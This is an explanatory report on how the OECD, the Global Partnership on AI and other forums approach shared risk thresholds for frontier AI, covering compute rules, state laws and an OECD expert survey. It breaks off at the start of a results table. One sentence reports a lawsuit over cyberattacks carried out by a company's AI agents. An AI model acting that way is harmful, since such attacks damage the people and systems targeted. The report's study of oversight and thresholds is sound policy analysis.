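# Intergovernmental forums on AI policy and shared risk thresholds for advanced AI

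## What these forums do and what a risk threshold is

Several international bodies collect evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) and bring governments together to discuss it. They include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has been run jointly with the OECD since July 2024. The G7 group of large industrial democracies has its own process on AI. Governments also meet at AI summits, at the United Nations and through a network of national institutes that test models. Some of these bodies have tried to agree on thresholds for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (also called frontier AI). A threshold is a point fixed in advance at which somebody must assess a model further, add safeguards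 or take some other action.

One reason to do this across borders is that a company trains a model in one country and people use it in nearly all of them, while the rules and official tests are national or, in the United States, often belong to a single state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but the harms reach further. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The same month the European Commission, the EU's executive, was questioning OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported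 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Neither authority had an international standard for when a developer should hold a model back.

### Four jobs

A forum can do four jobs. It can collect evidence, such as what models can do and what has gone wrong with them. It can compare policies, so that a ministry can see what other countries have tried. Its members can agree on common methods, such as how to run an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do), so that two institutes testing the same model get comparable results. Finally, its members can agree on when to act.

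In these forums, states routinely share evidence, publish policies and adopt common tests. They rarely agree on when to act, probably because such an agreement restricts governments more. A state can do the first three and still decide each case as it pleases. A shared threshold takes away part of that freedom, and the states with the leading companies have the most to give up. The other work still matters for thresholds, because nobody can apply a shared one without a common way to tell whether a model has crossed it.

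Almost everything these forums have produced on AI is non-binding. Declarations, principles and voluntary codes are political promises, which governments and companies can make quickly and drop without breaking any law. Treaties bind the states that ratify them and usually take years to negotiate.

Non-binding texts can still acquire legal weight through domestic law. Under the New York law, a large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it incorporates international standards, and the state can fine it for violating that framework. In California, state officials must review the legal definition of a frontier model every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists thresholds in international standards among the factors they must consider. A threshold agreed at a forum could therefore enter a statute without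 a treaty.

### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds differ mainly in what somebody has to measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

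A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as carrying out a network attack unaided. Companies favour this kind of threshold, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use them in their frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies in which a company states its own thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. One attraction is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Testers can give a model a task and see whether it finishes. But harm depends on more than capability. A model that can break into networks is more dangerous when anyone can download it than when only twenty vetted engineers have access.

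A risk threshold sets a level of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The standard example comes from civil aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The figure appears in OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The post reports on a session at the AI Action Summit with experts, including some from aviation and nuclear power. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a number for AI soon. The systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose model can go wrong in too many ways to list. Others answered that nuclear power was also a young industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair argument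 for starting the discussion early, but it doesn't resolve the lack of data on AI.

New York state law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. This definition puts numbers on severity but not on likelihood, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree on whether a risk is material. To prevent this, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a risk threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding.

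A red line rules out a use, behaviour or capability altogether. The EU prohibits social scoring, for example. A company that breaks such a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports. Applying this ban still takes some judgement, because it also covers systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such output.

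All four kinds involve a choice about how much danger people should accept. The OECD post notes that numbers can hide this choice. Somebody had to decide that one in a billion was safe enough, even though the figure looks like an engineering finding.

### What happens after a crossing

The trigger is the action that follows when a model crosses a threshold, such as a notification, a meeting, added safeguards or a halt. People often treat the threshold and the trigger as one thing. The OECD post, for example, counts the safeguards as part of a capability threshold, though it notes that others do not. But governments could agree on either the threshold or the trigger without agreeing on both.

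The US states of California, New York and Illinois already set their threshold at 10^26 operations. In California, a developer above it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the period to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, the first consequence of reaching 10^25 FLOP is a duty to notify the Commission within two weeks, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*.

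A developer that crosses a compute threshold may also have to set capability thresholds. In New York, a developer above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write down its own capability thresholds and the mitigations it will apply when an assessment shows a problem. The state lets the company choose both but requires it to follow what it wrote, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

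Some triggers for government action don't depend on a set threshold. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that state officials be able to order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous if the company refuses to contain them. This would let officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but developers would not know in advance what could lead to a shutdown, and other governments would have no fixed threshold to match. The OECD post lists what to do after a threshold is crossed as an open question, so the summit session did not settle it.

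### Counting compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

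training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach the American threshold at about 42 trillion tokens and would stay below the European one if training stopped at 4 trillion.

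Many current models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both lines. Developers also now follow the first training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. California and New York both count the operations used for this, along with those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications. If the developer of the invented model in its original form spent a further 7.2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would rise from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26, above the American line.

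### The lines in law

The European threshold is in force. Duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left the threshold at 10^25, as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows. A model above the threshold is presumed to present systemic risk, but its provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

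Whether to change the threshold has been in dispute for over a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold itself by delegated act. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

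The American figure of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government at that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the figure. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. The three statutes share most of their definitions, so the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. Legislators copied an existing definition rather than negotiating one in a forum. Copying is probably the easiest way to arrive at a common threshold, but the conditions that trigger each law's duties still differ.

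It is less clear how long the state thresholds will last. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but none of the federal attempts to override those laws has been a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also starts at 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A November outline of a new version would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At the start of December, there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

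### Why compute is a weak proxy for danger

Regulators chose compute because it is convenient. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so the law can identify a model before it exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says legislators rely on compute mainly because it makes models easy to pick out early, "albeit imperfectly". Outsiders can also make a fair estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. When California's officials review their definition, they must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, but none of them concerns how dangerous the model is.

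Compute is linked to danger because more training has generally produced more capable models. That link weakens as developers find better methods. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with 9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. A real case close to this is R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was built on an earlier model, V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, about a third of the European threshold, not counting the further training that produced R1. On DeepSeek's own figures, R1 came close in mathematics and programming to OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then on sale.

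The training total also leaves out computation at the time of use. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a thousand-token answer. If it works through ten million tokens on one hard problem, trying approaches and checking them, it uses 8 × 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Models often do much better with this extra work, but it doesn't change the training total, so two systems with the same total may differ a good deal in what they can do.

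Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. One of the resulting models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, by DeepSeek's count, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even if that small model had been trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give only 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the European threshold. Contest mathematics is a narrow skill and not a dangerous one, so the result shows only that small models can acquire some abilities from large ones with little compute. Evaluations are needed to find out whether dangerous abilities transfer as easily.

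New York's original bill addressed this problem with a separate clause for models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law has no such clause either, though its text acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks and recommends that future safety laws consider more than compute, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

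Meanwhile, a growing number of models exceed the compute thresholds. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* (Mondaq, 2025) cites a forecast of about 30 models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold meant for frontier models would then cover many that are well behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms and distillation are reasons to lower it. Both arguments are sound, and no single number can address both, which may be part of why the Commission has been slow to pick a new one.

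The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* treats compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That seems the most defensible role for it, although the experts who answered the 2024 *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* were divided on the matter. Other proposals add measures alongside compute. A California expert report of June 2025 recommended that thresholds account for capabilities, risk and downstream impact, such as the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Researchers at the European Commission have proposed a model's reach, the number of people who use it, as described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. These measures relate more closely to actual harm than compute does, but they are available later,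 because testers can measure capabilities only once a model exists and nobody knows how many people will use it until after its release.

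## The OECD's AI Policy Observatory and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD began work on AI in 2016, when the G7's technology ministers, meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, first proposed that governments should deal with AI internationally. The OECD held a forum that year and a conference the next, then asked an expert group to work out principles that governments could share. In May 2019 its member countries adopted the resulting OECD AI Principles, which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

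The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which countries promise to follow but which has no legal force. Five of the ten principles concern AI systems themselves, which should be transparent, safe and accountable, among other things. The other five are recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for new jobs. A 2024 update added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The text doesn't define undue harm, so developers have no fixed threshold at which to act.

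The Principles' general wording probably made them easier to accept. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. More than 50 countries have agreed to the OECD's text, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). China has thus endorsed much of the same language as the OECD's members, though it is not a member of the Global Partnership on AI, which now works from the OECD's Principles.

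### From a panel to a partnership

In June 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recounts. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess the evidence for governments. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether AI needed a central international organisation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) cites some proposals for a single agency and others that relied on coordinating committees, common standards and existing international law. An advisory panel was a more modest option because it would have had no power over anyone.

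The United States still objected at the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, where every other member backed the plan. Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, according to Brookings, and the US dropped its objection in 2020 partly because it wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China. It got most of what it wanted: the OECD became the host, the OECD Principles became the foundation, and the word "panel" was removed from the name because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

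On 15 June 2020, fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). India and Singapore were the only founding countries outside the OECD. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). By then, GPAI's experts had started work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

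### Why the first version failed

GPAI had its secretariat at the OECD, but two national centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria in Paris, oversaw its work. Brookings reports that other members thought the two founders held control and felt little ownership. The arrangement also made fundraising hard, because a government can rarely pay another government's research centre. Countries had joined expecting contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. The budget was therefore uncertain, and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

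Members and experts also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the original mission, to "bring countries and experts together to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". Many of the experts took "guide" to mean that they would recommend policy. The US and some large European governments had insisted from the start that officials would make policy in bodies like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI would supply practical tools to implement it. According to Brookings, this left the experts frustrated and produced few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing work that governments could use, including a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and experts who wanted some influence gradually moved towards it.

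The Brookings commentary is warm towards the OECD and in places reads like a case for the merger, but the record left by GPAI's own experts broadly agrees with it, in politer language. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which covers 2022, the experts asked above all for a stronger relationship with member governments. Their chair, Joanna Shields, asked those governments to trust the experts, listen to them and act on their research. A year later the group had 150 experts and 18 projects, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), but its new chair, Inma Martinez, was still writing about barriers between experts and members. When the two sides met for a workshop in Montreal that September, the organisers cancelled one of the three tracks, on climate change, because too few people wanted to attend.

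By then the hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was about to expire. GPAI (2024), the secretariat's concept note for the merger, records that members failed to negotiate a replacement in 2023 and secured a six-month extension, until 30 June 2024. A working group that began with 18 members met five times and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Members chose the merger. The final text went to ministers on 26 June with a deadline of 28 June for comments, and silence counted as approval. A week later, at a summit in New Delhi, members announced what the declaration, GPAI (2024), calls an "integrated partnership".

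The merger settled how GPAI is funded and who runs its work. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, and countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, whereas GPAI's members had each been paying €54,000. The centres lost their controlling position. Whether the merger resolved the disagreement over the mission is harder to judge. Experts still advise and governments still decide, but the experts now belong to the same structure as the officials who write OECD policy, so their advice can reach those officials more directly.

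### Who belongs

The merged partnership started with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part. Brookings presents this membership as a gain in diversity, which is true for the OECD but not for GPAI, where the share of non-OECD countries fell from about a fifth to about a seventh. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) gives GPAI 29 members in March 2024, consisting of the EU and 28 countries that already included all six from outside the OECD. The 16 countries added by the merger were therefore all OECD members.

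Two more non-OECD countries joined in February 2026. Malta's economy ministry announced the country's acceptance on 13 February in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), and Saudi Arabia then joined at the AI summit in New Delhi, bringing the membership to 46. Egypt may be the 47th member. Some time after the summit, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported in *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي بدعوة من منظمة التعاون والتنمية* that Egypt had formally joined at the OECD's invitation. If so, it is the second African member, after Senegal.

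The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out three conditions for applicants. An applicant must adhere to the OECD Principles, show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and be able to nominate experts in the subject. It also commits to the €20,000 fee, and all existing members must agree.

Saudi Arabia's admission makes it hard to see the second condition as a strict test. Ministers meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 issued a declaration reaffirming democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law as values all members shared (GPAI, 2024). Members may have decided to apply the condition loosely in order to widen the partnership. That would be defensible, but it weakens the claim that shared values hold the group together and makes China's continued absence look more like a matter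 of geopolitics.

China is the most important country missing from the OECD's list, which also omits Russia, Indonesia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Because admission requires consensus, the US alone could keep China out. China's absence is a serious gap for a shared threshold because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release some of the strongest openly downloadable models, and the government that regulates them would not be party to a threshold agreed by GPAI's members.

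### How it decides

GPAI works by consensus, so one member can hold up a report, a declaration or the admission of an applicant. The Plenary, where every member has a seat, makes most decisions. It meets twice a year to set the work programme, admit new members and approve reports, and it can decide in writing between meetings. Ministers meet as the Council, in principle once a year, to give general direction. A Steering Group of interested members prepares proposals but has no power to decide. Businesses, trade unions, civil society groups and technical bodies can speak in the Plenary but do not take part in its decisions.

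The OECD secretariat drafts reports in two stages, working with the relevant experts in both. It first writes an outline and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text and submits it to the Plenary, which can ask for changes or clear the report for publication. Databases follow a lighter procedure. The secretariat shows members a proposal and revises it before the database goes live, then updates the contents itself and keeps the Plenary informed.

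More than 500 specialists now belong to the expert community. Members nominate them, and the secretariat can invite others to fill gaps. Montreal and Paris still have their centres, and Tokyo also has one, at the research institute NICT. All three are nationally funded and run applied projects. Each has a seat on the Steering Group but is only an observer in the Plenary, so centres that once controlled the work now have to propose it. Experts who don't want to wait for the Plenary can publish under a separate, affiliated brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but they have to find their own funding.

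The first Council after the merger, held in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, shows how consensus works on a non-binding declaration. The summary record, GPAI (2025), describes a suggestion to mention UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which nearly every country adopted in 2021. The chair left the mention out because members did not fully agree. One delegation recorded its own interpretation of the word "gender". Another supported the declaration but needed more time for domestic approval, and the declaration could not count as adopted until that approval came. A risk threshold that might prevent a member's leading company from launching a product would have to pass through the same procedure.

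### The policy database

The partnership's most visible product is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website built around a database of AI policies called the Policy Navigator. The OECD says on one page of the site that the database covers "more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations", and on another that it covers "almost 70 countries". Both figures may be right, since the larger one includes bodies that are not countries.

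Governments supply much of the content. Each names a national contact point, usually an official who works on AI policy, who submits entries that OECD analysts can then edit. One entry, OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), was added by a national contact point on 18 May 2026 and updated by an OECD analyst nine days later. Its overview still presents GPAI's structure before the merger, with four working groups and two centres, in Montreal and Paris, as current. Because this error survived an update by the organisation that hosts GPAI, entries about ministries that OECD analysts know less well probably contain errors too.

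Suppose Egypt's contact point enters the country's second national AI strategy, which runs from 2025 to 2030, in the OECD's policy database. The entry records the strategy's name in the original language, the category and type of initiative, its status and starting year, whether it is binding, and which of the OECD Principles it serves. An analyst checks the entry and may correct it. An official drafting Senegal's strategy can then filter the database for national strategies that started in 2025, find Egypt's among them, and open the documents to see how each country pays for computing power or trains civil servants. The OECD can also use these fields to compare all countries at once. In June 2021, it published an early comparison of this kind, on how far national policies had put the Principles into practice.

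The observatory's fields help users find policies but are poor for comparing their contents. An official who wanted to know which countries have a compute threshold, and at what level, could filter for binding measures but would then have to read the laws one by one. Counting entries can also mislead. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports that at the New Delhi summit, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority said his country ranked third in the world for contributions to the observatory, with over 60 policies submitted. That ranking reflects how many policies a government submits, so a country with one comprehensive AI law would rank far below a country with sixty small programmes.

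Two newer tools build on this material. The AI Policy Toolkit helps a government map its existing policies, choose priorities and look at examples from elsewhere. It is mainly for countries outside the partnership, some of which are helping to write it. The OECD.AI Index is an attempt to score how far each country has implemented the ten Principles. The scores will attract more attention than the database does, so governments will have a stronger reason to report favourably on themselves.

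### Incidents and capabilities

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The distinction matters for thresholds because a rule that covers only incidents applies only after harm has occurred.

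The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies these definitions to the news. Software collects press articles, picks out those that describe an incident or hazard, and groups those about the same event. This is cheap and fast and requires no cooperation from companies, but it can find only what journalists cover. A rising count may reflect more harm or more interest in AI, and a dangerous failure inside a laboratory will be missing until somebody makes it public.

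Incident reports from the developers themselves would fill part of that gap if they were comparable. The OECD has published a common reporting framework as a benchmark for countries to adopt, while leaving them free to respond to incidents under their own laws. California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports, with different deadlines. If all three required the same information in the same form, officials in other countries could combine the reports. But the framework lets each country decide which events count, so two countries using identical forms could still collect very different sets of cases. Even an incomplete record would be useful, because the shortage of past incidents is one reason nobody can yet set a numerical risk threshold for AI.

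The AI Capability Indicators, still in beta, compare AI with people on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and handling objects. Experts rate current AI on a five-level scale for each ability, using test results where good tests exist and their own judgement where they don't. The top level means that AI matches people across the whole ability. The scale is useful to ministers because they can understand it without knowing what the tests involve.

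The indicators would make poor capability thresholds, though. Under their frontier safety frameworks, companies check whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A general rating for problem solving is little help in judging that, and a model could become much better at breaking into computer networks without moving up a level on any of the nine scales. Expert panels also take time to agree on a rating, while developers release new models every few weeks. Governments could still reuse the method, in which experts first describe the levels in plain words and then decide which test results would show that a model has reached each one.

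### Does any of this change policy?

The best evidence of the OECD's influence on AI policy is its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording, so the most detailed AI law in force applies to a category that OECD experts defined. The G20 similarly drew on the OECD Principles. In both cases, the OECD offered a finished text when others needed one.

The evidence that GPAI's own projects influenced policy is much thinner. In its 2023 report, GPAI claims that experts presented some of their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that this work ended up in "Executive Orders and AI directives". The report doesn't name any order, directive or clause, so that claim cannot be checked.

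Egypt has adhered to the OECD Principles since 2021, and El Balad reports that its current strategy reflects that commitment. In September 2026, Egypt's planning minister announced intensive cooperation with the OECD on formulating a national AI strategy, although the country was already carrying one out, as Whitehead (2026) points out in *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy*. This may be a sign that governments value the OECD's advice enough to seek more of it. It could equally mean that a strategy is easy to produce with the OECD's help, and that another one is little evidence of what a government does. Testing these explanations would require tracking budgets and enforcement in countries that used the OECD's tools and in similar countries that didn't.

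The partnership is easy to criticize for being slow. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, GPAI's American members asked the experts for a quick analysis. The experts' chair convened the working groups in January, and the resulting town hall took place on 15 May 2023, five and a half months after the release. The merger improved staffing, but it also introduced a procedure in which a report normally goes twice to the Plenary, which meets about every six months. Written approval can shorten the process, but the delay would still seriously weaken a threshold that needed revising whenever developers found a more efficient training method.

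Brookings answers that a body of moderate size with a common outlook is quicker than the alternative, the United Nations. It points out that the G7's discussions in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD Principles, which led in turn to the G20's. This is a good argument for starting with a small group on principles, because a country loses little by endorsing them late. It is weaker for thresholds, since a country that stays out can gain an advantage by letting its companies train models that others have agreed to hold back. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2020 that the OECD's forum would need to represent the entire international community to be the undisputed centre of AI policy. Six years later, the partnership has added only a handful of countries and is still far from doing so.

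Self-reporting is harder to defend, but nobody has found another way to cover 80 jurisdictions. The OECD could not afford to research every policy in every language, and a contact point at least knows which documents exist. An entry written by the government concerned is good enough for a ministry looking for examples, but not for checking whether a country has kept a promise, which a shared threshold would require.

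### What the Council asked for in 2026

Ministers met again as the Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs. They adopted no declaration this time. The co-chairs' summary, OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), lists proposed projects, most of which extend existing work. Members want the Policy Navigator to track more policies and the catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI to include more open-source software. They also want the policy toolkit developed with countries outside the partnership, a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors, and wider use of the reporting framework that the OECD runs for companies under the G7's Hiroshima process.

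Two items on the list relate more closely to dangerous systems. Members asked for continued analysis of agentic AI, nine months before AI agents were at the centre of California's lawsuit against OpenAI. They also asked for live data on computing capacity and investment. Capacity data would help identify which countries need to agree to a compute threshold, because it would show which ones have enough chips to train a frontier model. It would not show how much of that capacity went into any one model. The summary doesn't mention thresholds, but the OECD has separately asked experts and the public what thresholds for advanced AI should look like.

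## The OECD's survey and consultation on thresholds for advanced AI

In early 2024 the UN's advisory board on AI was considering whether someone should rate AI models on a scale from "untenable" risk down to low or none. In a comment on the board's plans, the OECD (2024) suggested that its 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems might help define the risk thresholds. That May, at the AI summit in Seoul, governments and companies promised to set thresholds for advanced AI without settling how, and that summer the OECD began asking people how to set them.

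### The public consultation

The OECD opened the consultation on its website on 26 July 2024 on behalf of the co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. It later moved the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. The OECD's announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, acknowledges that some people consider the existing thresholds, mostly amounts of compute, "somewhat arbitrary".

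The OECD asked six open questions. It asked which publications on thresholds people had found useful, how well compute thresholds suit the risks of advanced AI, and what other kinds of thresholds would be valuable. It also asked how governments or companies could set specific thresholds and measure real systems against them, and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds one. Finally, it invited any other advice on designing thresholds.

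Anyone could answer after signing in, and 45 people did, including Yoshua Bengio, Rossi herself and someone using the name Herp Derpingson. Twenty-five argued that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. Nineteen saw an advantage in using compute to assess a system before anyone builds it. Twenty-six wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds, three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed them. One respondent said that a threshold becomes "a decorative measure" if it is set too high, and leaves regulators with too many models to examine if it is set too low.

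Among the alternatives, 19 people proposed capability thresholds. Fourteen proposed thresholds based on how and where people use a system or how many users it has, 13 preferred levels of risk, and 11 focused on a system's autonomy. Five suggested economic impact, such as how much value AI adds by automating research. For systems that cross a threshold, 15 people wanted continuous monitoring and testing, and 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability. Only five mentioned compulsory outside evaluation through licensing or certification. Because people wrote whatever came to mind, these counts show which ideas they raised but are a poor guide to how many would have supported each one if asked.

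### How the expert survey worked

The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, published on 29 August 2025, presents the results of both the survey and the consultation. It was written by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Eunseo Choi, Kasumi Sugimoto and Karine Perset of the OECD, and Bosco Hung and Robert Trager of Oxford.

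The survey's organisers invited 379 people, 268 of whom belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. The other 111 were AI researchers from outside the network, at universities, institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After three deadline extensions, 166 of those invited (43.8%) had taken part. Of the respondents, 25.9% came from academia, 24.1% from the public sector, 21.6% from the private sector and 20.7% from civil society. Almost two-thirds of respondents were men, and 61% were based in the United States, Britain or France.

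Respondents saw 98 statements, such as "Thresholds should be easy to communicate", grouped under 13 questions. They could answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), say they didn't know, or skip the statement. The paper charts the full percentages but discusses the results mainly as averages. An average of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree", while an average near zero can come from either indifference or opposing views that cancel out.

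Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (average score 1.56). They also wanted authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and update them periodically (1.47). They agreed that countries should set thresholds in similar ways as far as possible (1.14). The survey had no more direct question about a shared international threshold.

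### Results for each kind of threshold

The table shows average scores on the scale from −2 to +2.

| Kind of threshold | Some thresholds should be of this kind | Best-supported use | Best-supported response to a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
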